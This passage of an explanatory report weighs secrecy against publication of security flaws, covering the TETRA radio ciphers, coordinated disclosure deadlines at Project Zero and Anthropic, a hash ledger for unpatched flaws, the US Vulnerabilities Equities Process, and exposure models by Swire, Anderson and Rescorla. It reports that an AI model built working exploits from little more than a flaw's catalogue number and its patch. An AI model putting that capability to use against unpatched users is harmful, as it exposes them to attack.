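Others had known that TEA1, the cipher with the shortened key, was weak. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked 2006 diplomatic cable, about Italian exports to Iran, that described the encryption as "less than 40-bits". One of the developers told Crypto Museum that the reduction to 32 bits was clearly visible in the code. Meijer and colleagues think hostile states probably had the specification too. They can't prove it, but the cable shows that people who were neither radio makers nor customers knew of the weakness.

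Murgatroyd, the ETSI committee chair, told Zetter he thought a 32-bit key would have been secure 25 years earlier. The researchers responded by running their attack on an ordinary laptop from 1998.

The researchers found five flaws, and most of the others give openness less support. Murgatroyd pointed out that, apart from the TEA1 weakness, the flaws lay in the protocol, the rules by which the radios communicate, which ETSI had always published. Meijer and colleagues accept that someone could have found one of the most serious flaws without seeing the ciphers, and they speculate that secrecy about the ciphers discouraged research on the rest. They may be right, but publishing a design only makes scrutiny possible, and someone still has to spend the time and money on it. The published protocol went more than twenty years without a thorough public analysis, much as the encyclopaedia article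 on lock-picking went unheeded.

ETSI had by then designed three replacement ciphers and planned to keep those secret too, on what Murgatroyd called the strong recommendation of governments. He told Zetter that ETSI could publish them on its own authority and that he didn't know why it didn't. Within months, in November 2023, ETSI voted to release all seven ciphers, old and new, according to Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*. In ETSI's statement, Murgatroyd invited independent academic review. ETSI officially published the original set in *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications* (2024).

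Public analysis has given users of TEA3, a cipher for emergency services outside Europe, better grounds for trusting it than they had when only ETSI and governments could vouch for it. One cryptographer had told Zetter that an odd component in the cipher strongly suggested a deliberate backdoor, and had predicted a published attack within a year. *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (2025) reports another suspicious feature, that the 80-bit register that handles the key splits into two 40-bit parts. But the cryptographers who studied it couldn't turn this into a practical attack.

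In 2023 Midnight Blue advised TEA1 users to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that scrambles a message all the way from one radio to another. The researchers then extracted one version of that layer, which was also secret, from a Sepura radio, and in August 2025 it emerged that this version was weak too. Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025) reports that it compresses its 128-bit key to 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

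The Stack lists six new vulnerabilities, four of them critical. One lets an attacker without the key insert speech into an encrypted voice channel. It isn't clear who uses the weakened version or whether they know it is weakened, so some TEA1 users who followed the 2023 advice may have added a second secretly shortened key to the first.

### Obscurity as an added layer

Murgatroyd told Zetter that obscurity is "also a way of maintaining security". Many advocates of open design accept a narrower version of this claim. Meijer and colleagues write that the loss of a secret design need not be fatal if nobody relied on the secrecy. An owner can test this by asking whether the system would still be secure if the design were published tomorrow. If it would, keeping the design secret still helps, because attackers must spend extra time working it out.

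Bramah's false notches worked in a similar way. According to the encyclopaedia article, they made picking hopeless, but Hobbs and Dodd replied that they only made it slower. A delay is useful on a shop door, where a burglar has to finish before somebody walks past, but much less useful on a strongbox that the burglar can take home.

Shannon's reasoning shows how little security a secret design can add by itself. Hiding the design would have made up for the 48 bits TEA1 lost from its key only if attackers had thought ETSI equally likely to have chosen any of about 280 trillion ciphers. Even then, one successful extraction of the design would have removed that uncertainty for every user at once.

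An added layer of secrecy also keeps out friendly reviewers. Meijer and colleagues argue that ETSI's restrictions probably hindered scientists more than spies, who have fewer qualms about breaking a licence agreement. The legal scholar Peter Swire sets out conditions under which hiding information hinders attackers more than it hinders defenders.

Zetter suggested a compromise to Murgatroyd in which outside researchers would examine the secret ciphers, give ETSI time to fix any problems and then publish their findings but not the ciphers. Murgatroyd saw nothing wrong with the idea, as long as the reviewers didn't release the ciphers. The right to publish would be the important part. According to Crypto Museum, other members of ETSI's group of cryptographers had evaluated TEA1 before it became a standard and could have seen the shortened key. Pipeline operators needed someone who had read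 the cipher to tell them the real length of the key, but they didn't need to read the cipher themselves.

The case for an added layer doesn't cover unrepaired flaws. The Saflok locks of early 2023, for example, would have failed the newspaper test. Bellovin and Bush dislike hiding flaws, but they accept "a short but reasonable early warning" so the maker can write and test a patch. Midnight Blue withheld its attack code and said nothing publicly about TETRA for more than a year and a half. Dutch guidelines suggest six months for hardware, but the radios were hard to fix and many of their owners were hard to find.

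## The case for secrecy with a deadline

A third position, between restricting knowledge of a flaw and publishing it, starts from the early warning that Bellovin and Bush would give to makers. Its supporters want the finder to tell the people who can repair the flaw, stay silent for a limited time and then tell everyone. They accept that publishing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, but they share Littlefield's suspicion that makers who can count on silence will be slow to make repairs. They disagree mostly about how long the silence should last and who can extend it.

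### From report to publication

Coordinated disclosure is the usual name for telling the maker first, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. The steps are roughly these:

1. The finder sends the maker a report, usually with a small program that triggers the flaw. Many finders also state the date on which they will publish.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw and confirms it, or explains why it isn't a flaw. If nobody replies, the finder can ask an outside coordinator for help. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the policy of an AI company whose models search for flaws, this should happen after 15 days without a reply from 2027.
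3. The finder and the maker keep an embargo, an agreed period in which the holders of a weakness stay silent. Sometimes they let in other companies that build on the product.
4. The maker writes and tests a fix. The finder often checks it, because first attempts can miss part of the problem.
5. The maker releases the fix with an advisory, a notice that tells users which versions have the flaw and what to do. The flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.
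6. The finder publishes the technical details, often some weeks later so that users have time to install the fix.

Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, so a skilled attacker can often work out the flaw from the fix. Between the last two steps, a user who hasn't installed the fix is therefore in more danger than before the maker released it.

### Many makers, one flaw

The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon team whose silence annoyed Littlefield. The Pentagon's research agency set it up in late 1988, weeks after the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers and the people fighting it struggled to reach one another. CERT/CC's reasons for calling in a coordinator include disputes, inexperienced finders and flaws that involve many parties.

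When many makers share a flaw, any one of them can spoil the embargo for the rest, because the first patch shows attackers what is wrong with the other products. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, found a flaw in WPA2, the Wi-Fi encryption standard that nearly every phone and laptop used. He told the makers whose products he had tested, and realised from their answers that the flaw was in the standard itself. He then brought in CERT/CC, which wrote to a long list of makers on 28 August. The flaw was made public on 16 October, when CERT/CC published a single notice with the status of each maker's products. The OpenBSD operating system project had already released its fix in August, with Vanhoef's reluctant consent, and he decided that next time he would notify the project later.

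CERT/CC adopted a deadline in 2000. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it now publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier or later if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the fix requires changing an established standard. The Wi-Fi makers had 49 days between CERT/CC's letter and publication.

### Google's 90 days

Project Zero, a team that Google created in 2014 to look for zero-days in its own and other companies' products, probably did the most to make deadlines normal. Its researchers had previously let makers choose the disclosure date for over a decade, according to the team's FAQ (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

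Fixing a flaw takes engineers' time now, while delaying the fix has no effect that customers can notice. If the finder has promised to wait for a fix, the maker can keep the flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it. A deadline ends the secrecy on a date the maker doesn't control, after which customers can ask why they have no patch.

By July 2025 Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch. Since February 2015, makers had fixed 1,629 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in a grace period of up to 14 more days. About one in eight of these fixes therefore came in the grace period, which suggests that makers plan their work around the date. Project Zero also reports that one maker, which it doesn't name, became 40 percent faster at responding over seven years, though this is the team's own comparison.

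The grace period followed a dispute over Project Zero's decision to publish flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's software when the companies missed the deadline, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). In one case, the company's regular monthly patch was due two days later.

In 2021 Google's Project Zero began giving users 30 days to install a fix before it published the details of a flaw. Under this *90+30 policy*, if a maker fixed a flaw on day 47, the details came out on day 77. If the maker missed the 90-day deadline and had no grace period, they came out on day 90. Makers had only seven days to fix a flaw that attackers were already using. The team extended its deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processor chips that stayed under embargo for 216 days.

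The extra 30 days didn't help people whose devices depended on more than one company. A chip maker may finish its fix in time, but a phone's owner has to wait until the phone maker builds that fix into an update. Willis (2025) announced a trial meant to shorten this wait. Under the trial, Project Zero named the maker and product within about a week of each report and gave the report's date and deadline, but no technical details. Phone makers could then ask their suppliers which fixes were coming.

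This partly answers Littlefield, who wanted administrators to hear about flaws before a fix arrived. But someone who reads that Apple's "Image Codecs" have a flaw can't do much about it. The trial has also revealed little about the full process from reporting a flaw to protecting a user's phone. As of 3 November, Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed 57 closed reports from 2026, but only 11 included the date when the first user's device was protected.

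The list did embarrass Google. Of the six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix, five concerned Google's own Android system or Pixel phones, including two from 17 March. In a comment under Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Ian McKellar had objected that Google isn't neutral because it benefits when customers lose confidence in its competitors, but the team at least publishes Google's failures too.

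### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Project Zero abandoned the 90+30 rule on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that AI had made flaws faster to find and made it more likely that several people would find the same one. Her team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. AI had also made it so easy to work out a flaw from its patch that the 30 days allowed for installing the patch gave users a false sense of secrecy.

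The team now publishes 90 days after the report, whatever the maker has done by then. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The 90-day period keeps quickly fixed flaws secret for longer than before, because a flaw fixed on day 47 becomes public on day 90 instead of day 77, unless the maker asks for earlier publication. The 30-day deadline will be much harder for makers to meet. On the list of 57 closed reports, makers had dealt with only 19 within 30 days, though they were working to a 90-day deadline, so this doesn't show how fast they could work.

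Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic gave a similar reason, that a bug one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. It will negotiate longer deadlines for products that are hard to update, presumably including hotel locks.

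The two organisations disagree about what happens after a fix. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, although Silvanovich considers such a wait meaningless. She may be right about capable attackers, but the wait could still hold back those who need a written explanation.

They also disagree about whether more severe flaws should have shorter deadlines. Silvanovich argues that severity affects only the damage to users, not the chance that attackers find the flaw. But the expected harm from a delay is that chance multiplied by the damage, so a maker with two flaws and one engineer should normally start with the more severe one. Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws encourages this. It also means that if the maker misses its deadlines, the most dangerous flaws become public first.

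Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, saw little point in an embargo for flaws that AI tools find. In May 2026 he called them "pretty much by definition not secret", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. According to the project's documentation, several researchers often report the same bug on the same day. This is good evidence that such flaws are not secret in Linux, whose code anyone can download and search with the same tools, but weaker evidence for products whose code is harder to get.

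### Proving possession without revealing

An embargo makes a finder's claims hard for outsiders to check. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it said had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly describe them.

Seventeenth-century scientists had a similar problem. In 1610 Galileo recorded a discovery about Saturn as a jumble of letters so that he could later prove he had made it first. The astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a message about two moons of Mars. Anagrams are poor evidence because they can have more than one solution, so their author could choose a different one later.

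A cryptographic hash works better. It turns a document of any length into a short string, and changing one comma in the document produces a completely different string. The finder publishes the string now and the document later, and anyone can then compute the document's hash and compare it with the published string. To cheat, the finder would have to prepare two documents with the same hash, which for a 224-bit hash would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any computer can make.

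The document must also be hard to guess. If a finder hashed only the name of a program, an attacker could hash the names of all popular programs and look for a match. A long report with exact code locations avoids this problem.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published such hashes for unpatched flaws on the day of the announcement. The hashed documents included attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. The researchers promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They conceded that a hash proves nothing about the contents of a file, which could be empty. Until the document comes out, readers still have to take Anthropic's word that the flaw is real and serious.

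Anthropic later turned the idea into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. Otherwise a finder could publish thousands of hashes and later delete the worthless ones. The dates are less reliable because, as Anthropic warns, they come from its own records and can be earlier than the day a hash appeared on the page. A sceptic would need an independently saved copy of the page to check when a hash was published.

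The ledger also helped outsiders see whether Anthropic was meeting its deadlines. Within weeks of the ledger's launch, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that were more than 90 days old and still undisclosed. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed its deadline and gave the makers of the affected software another 30 days. A deadline stops the maker from deciding how long a flaw stays secret, but the finder may still fail to enforce it.

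### "Nobody but us"

Intelligence agencies look for flaws partly to use them. In the United States, officials follow the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh that interest against the public's interest in having a flaw repaired. "Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests that agencies have at stake.

Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a review board. The board has representatives from ten bodies:

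- the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, the Treasury, Commerce and Energy
- the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Management and Budget

The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Defense Department and uses such flaws for spying, also runs the board's secretariat.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations, and asks whether another method would serve the same purpose. It also considers the effects on relations with industry and other countries. If the members can't agree, they vote. They can also compromise, for example by telling people how to protect themselves without describing the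 flaw.

Officials say that they disclose most flaws. In 2015 the NSA said that it disclosed 91 percent, but didn't say how long it had used them before doing so. In its first public tally, for the 2023 fiscal year, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws, ten of which the board had already considered in earlier years. The government didn't say how many flaws it kept, so nobody outside it can calculate the share.

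The argument for keeping a flaw secret often relies on the belief that "nobody but us" can use it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2013 that if an attack needs acres of supercomputers, the agency may reasonably conclude that no one else can carry it out. This makes some sense for attacks that require rare equipment, at least until the equipment gets cheaper. Exploiting an ordinary software bug takes only skill and time, and a finished exploit can leak, as the NSA's EternalBlue did in 2017.

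Unlike coordinated disclosure, the government's process has no final deadline. The board reviews the flaws it has kept secret each year, but it can keep them for another year, and meanwhile the maker can't work on a repair. Defenders of the process can rightly reply that a fixed date would destroy the value of a flaw being used to watch a hostile army, but users of the same product at home remain exposed for as long as the operation lasts.

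Some flaws don't reach the board because the charter allows exceptions for agreements with outside parties. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino shooters. The FBI then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of a tool but not the technical details.

### Slow makers and paid silence

People who favour longer secrecy object that when a maker is slow to fix a flaw, a deadline helps attackers and harms users who had no part in the delay. Project Zero replies that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly changes what attackers can do. Its reports usually describe only one part of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw. It adds that a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline.

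This reply was stronger before 2026. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built working exploits on its own from little more than a flaw's catalogue number and a pointer to its fix. An attacker with a similar model would need much less skill to finish a partial attack. Such models therefore make it more dangerous to publish an unfixed flaw, even as they shorten the time it can be kept secret. A shorter deadline is then justified only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, or if it makes repairs much faster.

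Makers told Silvanovich's team that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible, and that others might fix the bugs Project Zero reported before more serious ones. She responded by phasing in the shorter periods. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Anthropic's figures somewhat support this worry. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and knew of patches for 629. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys thought the makers' objection was fair, but that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

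Advocates of openness have a different complaint, that a contract can make an embargo permanent. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay finders for reports, and some require a non-disclosure agreement in return. Anthropic asks finders in its scheme to say nothing until it gives written permission. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that the partners who received early access to Mythos Preview also asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened.

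If a company pays for a report and the finder can publish only with its permission, the company is again free to delay the repair. Companies can answer that a paid report still leads to a repair and that nobody has to take the money, but neither point limits the delay. A contract could limit it by paying the finder for a fixed number of days of silence.

In 2019 the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh found that any website could pull a visitor with a Mac into a Zoom video call, often with the camera on. He refused Zoom's reward because its terms would have forbidden him to publish even after a fix. He gave the company 90 days to fix the flaw before he published. Zoom's fix was incomplete and left in place a hidden program that could reinstall Zoom on Macs whose owners had deleted it. Leitschuh published in July, and within two days Zoom had agreed to remove the program and Apple had deleted it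 from its customers' computers.

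## Models of when hiding a weakness helps

Leitschuh and Zoom disagreed about who should control the publication date, but both presumably wanted fewer strangers watching people through their cameras. Supporters of restriction, publication and deadlines mostly share that kind of goal and disagree about facts. Hobbs thought burglars already knew how to pick the locks he wrote about, Groves thought each extra person who understood the bomb was a danger, and Project Zero thinks makers repair flaws faster when they face a deadline. Any of these claims can be true of one weakness and false of another. Since the early 2000s, a few researchers have tried to state them precisely enough to work out which policy follows.

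### The pit under the leaves

Peter Swire, who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other, "loose lips sink ships" and "no security through obscurity". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. He ranks each as low or high, which gives four cases:

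| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military | Information sharing |

The date of a military attack belongs in the military box, because the enemy could use it and the soldiers who need it already have their orders. A cipher that remains strong after publication belongs in the open-source box. The information-sharing box is the difficult one. In early 2023 there was no fix for the flaw in Saflok locks, so news of it would have helped thieves much more than hotels. By early 2024 a fix existed and hotels had to install it, so both thieves and hotels could have used the news. The flaw had moved from the military box to the information-sharing box, which is a good reason for a temporary embargo.

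In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire explains why secrecy works better for armies than for software. He imagines a pit on the path to his house, covered with leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The first trespasser will probably fall in. But if he survives, or if his friends are watching, the next one will walk around it. Hiding the pit therefore works best when attackers are new, learn little from the attempt and can't tell anyone what they learned. Swire reduces these conditions to how closely each attack resembles a first attack.

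Hidden traps rarely protect software, because attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose a designer knows of twelve ways to tamper with a program and sets a hidden trap on eleven of them, so that a wrong move freezes the program for good. Someone with a single copy has a one-in-twelve chance of picking the safe route. Someone with a dozen copies can try every route and post the answer online, much as video game players publish walkthroughs within days of a game's release. Better traps don't change this much. If a hidden trap stops 9,999 attempts out of 10,000, an attacker with one attempt will almost certainly fail, but hackers who make a million attempts on a popular program can expect about 100 successes. They also risk very little, whereas an army that attacks a walled city loses soldiers each time.

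Dave Aitel, a security researcher, objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list that even the dozen copies were unnecessary, because an attacker can run one copy as often as he likes. Swire replied that an attacker can't do this when the program runs on someone else's system and he has only occasional access to it. The exchange suggests that the important difference is whether attackers can keep trying, not whether they are attacking software or a field.

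Defenders can sometimes make a repeated attack resemble a first one by changing their defences. If the owner of the path fills in old pits and digs new ones at random, a map of the old pits becomes useless, as a stolen password does after its owner changes it. Attackers also learn less from some defences than from a pit. A burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning where it is, so secrecy about monitoring may last longer than secrecy about a trap.

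Swire's other variable, how much disclosure helps defenders, depends on who has to act. An army can tell its own units about a danger and order them to respond. Microsoft couldn't have told only "authorized service representatives" about a flaw in its Outlook email program, because thousands or even millions of people would have had to install the patch and some would have talked. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when nobody can order them to act. Dormakaba's position was between the army's and Microsoft's, since it could contact hotels privately but couldn't make them pay for a technician.

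Adam Shostack pointed out in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that the model uses rankings instead of numbers. This matters little in the clear cases, but in the information-sharing box both effects are high, and someone deciding what to do needs to know which is higher.

### Why openness might make no difference

Swire treats how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders as two separate quantities. In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that the two cancel out under ideal conditions. He considered whole systems, such as a program whose source code anyone can read, not the publication of a single flaw.

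His argument begins with testing. Testers find the obvious bugs first, and then progressively rarer ones. The chance that bug number *i* survives *t* random tests is e^(−*Eᵢt*), where *Eᵢ* measures how easily the bug shows itself. When Anderson adds up the bugs that remain after long testing and repair, the chance that the next test causes a security failure is roughly:

*K / t*

Here *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Ten times as much testing therefore makes failures about ten times rarer.

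Suppose defenders have tested an open system for 10,000 hours, and an attacker now needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug they missed. If the owner had hidden the source code from everyone, including the testers, finding each bug might have taken five times as long. The defenders' 10,000 hours would then have achieved only as much as 2,000 hours on the open system and left more bugs behind. An attacker who could read the code would find one of these bugs in about 2,000 hours. Without the code, the attacker works five times more slowly and again needs about 10,000 hours.

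The result holds only if there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent, people find them at random and the maker fixes each one immediately. Some readers took it to mean that openness never matters. In a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson compared the result to a theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. In practice, because of small differences in the rules, some European governments raised huge sums from selling mobile phone spectrum and others raised very little. Auction designers can use the theorem to work out which conditions to check, and people checking a computer system can use Anderson's result in the same way.

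The condition that flaws are repaired immediately often isn't met. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. His own team once gave a maker nine months' notice before publication, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. If the maker doesn't repair what testers find, easier testing helps only the attackers. Anderson concluded that makers need the threat of publication after a fixed period, though his nine-month example shows that a deadline isn't always enough.

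Attackers also have an advantage in any system with many rare bugs, because they need to find only one. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours on average, but a defender who tests for a million hours has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having already found that bug.

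Bugs may not be independent, either. Banks protect the PINs of cash cards with special processors. Their design was fairly obscure and attracted little outside attention for most of two decades. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. Both sides can use this case, because obscurity seems to have worked for a long time, but it also kept away the people who might have found the flaws before so many banks depended on the processors.

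These departures can be large. When Anderson wrote his later paper, Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If the number of users had been the only difference in testing, Windows would have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson guessed that Linux matched Windows because its initial code was better and its testers were more effective.

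### The argument for telling nobody

Anderson's result doesn't cover what a researcher should do after finding a flaw. Eric Rescorla took up this question in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which he presented in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005. He doubted that finding and disclosing ordinary flaws reduced break-ins at all, and few researchers liked this conclusion.

Rescorla compares disclosure with complete silence, in which even the maker never hears about the flaw. In his model of disclosure, the finder tells the maker, who later releases a fix and a public description together. Attackers then exploit the flaw against everyone who hasn't installed the fix, at a cost he calls *C_pub*. His argument therefore applies to coordinated disclosure as well as full disclosure.

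If the finder stays silent, there may never be an attack. But there is some probability, *p_r*, that an attacker finds the same flaw. The attacker and a few associates then use it privately, at a cost of *C_priv*, until someone notices and the public phase follows anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if:

*p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub*

For example, if the private phase would cause 25 break-ins and the public phase 100, disclosure reduces the expected number of break-ins only when the chance of rediscovery is above 80 percent.

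To estimate the chance that two people will find the same flaw, Rescorla used a United States government database of flaws. He reasoned that if researchers were using up the supply of flaws in a program, they should find fewer as the program aged. He saw no significant decline in any of four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. He also grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. If the supply is so large that finding flaws barely reduces it, two people will rarely find the same one, and disclosing a flaw mostly creates attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

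He also considered the case where somebody eventually finds every flaw. Silence still postpones the harm, and he discounted later harm as economists discount later income. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, disclosure would be worthwhile only if the private phase made the total harm at least 12 percent worse. He thought this unlikely because owners patch slowly after disclosure, which lengthens the public phase, and because attackers' secrets reportedly leaked within about a month.

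The weakest step is the assumption that people find flaws in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a cryptography mailing list that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied in the same thread that the question was open and needed more study. Simon's objection is strong because researchers and attackers often use similar tools and look in similar places. A newly found flaw is probably easier to find than the average remaining flaw, so an estimate based on the total number of flaws will understate the chance of rediscovery. Rescorla partly concedes this in his paper, where he allows that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find.

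The evidence about the supply of flaws is also mixed. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Andy Ozment reported that researchers were depleting the flaws in the OpenBSD operating system. When he updated the analysis with more data, he found that the depletion began later and was slower than he had first estimated.

Rescorla also left out of his claim any pressure that publicity puts on makers to write better software, because he knew of no good data on it, and he exempted research into new kinds of flaw. He accepted that faster patching would lower *C_pub* and make disclosure more attractive, while tools for quickly building exploits from patches would have the opposite effect. AI models now seem to affect both sides of his inequality by raising *C_pub* and the chance of rediscovery.

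### Counting the days of exposure

Rescorla's inequality omits how many people know a secret and how long a repair takes, which are what supporters of need-to-know and of deadlines mostly argue about. The following calculation includes both. It is this report's own illustration and uses assumed inputs.

Suppose *N* holders know about a flaw, and each leaks it to attackers at a rate of *a* per day. Attackers also find it independently at a rate of *m* per day. The total rate at which the secret escapes is:

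*r = N × a + m*

By day *t*, the chance that it has escaped is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Adding up this chance over a repair that takes *T* days gives the expected number of days on which attackers hold the secret before the repair:

*T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r*

If the finder publishes at once, attackers know from the first day, but the repair takes only *S* days because customers are demanding it.

Let a secret repair take 90 days and a public one 30. Let each holder leak at a rate of 0.00001 per day, or about once in 270 years. Let attackers rediscover the flaw at a rate of 0.00055 per day, or about once in five years, which is close to the highest rate that Rescorla's data suggested. The results are then:

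| Situation | Expected days of exposure if restricted | Days of exposure if published |
|---|---|---|
| 20 holders | 3 | 30 |
| 2,000 holders | 49 | 30 |
| 20 holders, but one rediscovery a month | 62 | 30 |
| Attackers already know | 90 | 30 |

On these numbers, restriction is much better in the first situation and worse in the others. The three-day average comes from a 93 percent chance that the secret does not escape during the repair and a 7 percent chance of about 45 days' exposure. Most of that risk comes from rediscovery, so cutting the list from 20 holders to 10 would reduce the average by less than half a day.

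With the other inputs unchanged, restriction and publication break even at about 900 holders. Even with only 20 holders, publication is better if attackers rediscover the flaw more often than about once every three and a half months.

Expected exposure grows faster than repair time. Doubling the repair time in the first situation from 90 to 180 days would raise the expected exposure from three days to almost twelve, because the secret would have more time to leak and attackers would have longer to use it afterwards. This supports a deadline even when the list is short and well kept.

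### When a published day does more harm

The table treats every day of exposure as equally harmful, which biases the comparison against restriction, because publication makes the weakness available to every attacker while a leak may reveal it to only one. If a day after publication does five times as much harm as a day after a leak, 30 days of publication do as much harm as 150 days after a leak, so restriction does less harm even with 49 or 62 days of exposure.

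Restriction can be better even with a multiplier below five. With 2,000 holders, it is better if each day the flaw is public is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a day it is kept restricted, and with monthly rediscovery, if each public day is a little more than twice as harmful. But when most attackers already know the flaw, publication adds few new ones, so there is little reason to use a multiplier.

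The right multiplier is hard to determine. Researchers writing on an LSE blog compared full and coordinated disclosure using 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms. Attacks began and ended sooner after full disclosure, and the total number was about the same. Both methods end in publication, so the comparison doesn't measure the harm of a private leak, but it suggests that a higher rate of attack just after publication needn't mean more attacks overall.

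### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats leaks as independent, but if 20 holders share one mailbox, a single break-in can expose the secret. Rediscovery may also come in bursts, for instance when a new tool makes a whole class of flaws easy to find. A private attacker may do unusually large damage each day the weakness is exposed, since Rescorla expected such attackers to choose the most valuable targets.

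The number of people told can also affect how long the repair takes. The 2,000 holders might include engineers who can write the fix and technicians who can install it. If telling them cut the repair time from 90 days to 45, the expected exposure would fall from 49 days to about 16, which is better than publication even without a multiplier. An owner should therefore weigh the leak risk each new holder adds against the repair time that person saves.

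Some users remain exposed after the maker releases a fix. Anderson noted that most network attacks used flaws that were already public and had patches. Hotels that ignored the Saflok update remained exposed whichever policy the researchers chose. For a device that nobody can repair, there is no *T* or *S* to put into the formula, so the owner has to compare the cost of replacing the device with the harm of leaving it in use.

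The calculation also covers only one flaw at a time. Publishing a flaw may teach other designers to avoid the mistake or persuade customers to buy from a more careful maker, and these benefits could last much longer than 90 days.

Finally, whoever chooses between secrecy and publication may have goals other than minimizing the days of exposure. Swire's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, considers companies' commercial motives. A company may keep a flaw secret because disclosing it would help a competitor, even if its customers would be safer knowing about it.

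## How secrets leak, and whether they can be recalled

The comparison of restriction and publication depended partly on an invented leak rate of about one leak per holder every 270 years. Real figures are scarce because people who keep a secret successfully don't report how many of them there were. One published estimate comes from a study of conspiracy theories.

### Four in a million

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that NASA couldn't have faked the Moon landings without somebody talking. He assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, *p*, of giving it away in a year, on purpose or by accident, and that a single leak is enough. Among *N* people, the chance that at least one leaks in a given year is:

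*φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

He then used φ as the expected number of leaks per year, which makes the chance that the secret is out after *t* years:

*L = 1 − e^(−tφ)*

When the risk is small, φ is close to *N × p*. Doubling the number of holders therefore roughly doubles the risk, and so does keeping the secret for twice as long. A hundred people who hold a secret for a month run about the same risk as ten people who hold it for ten months.

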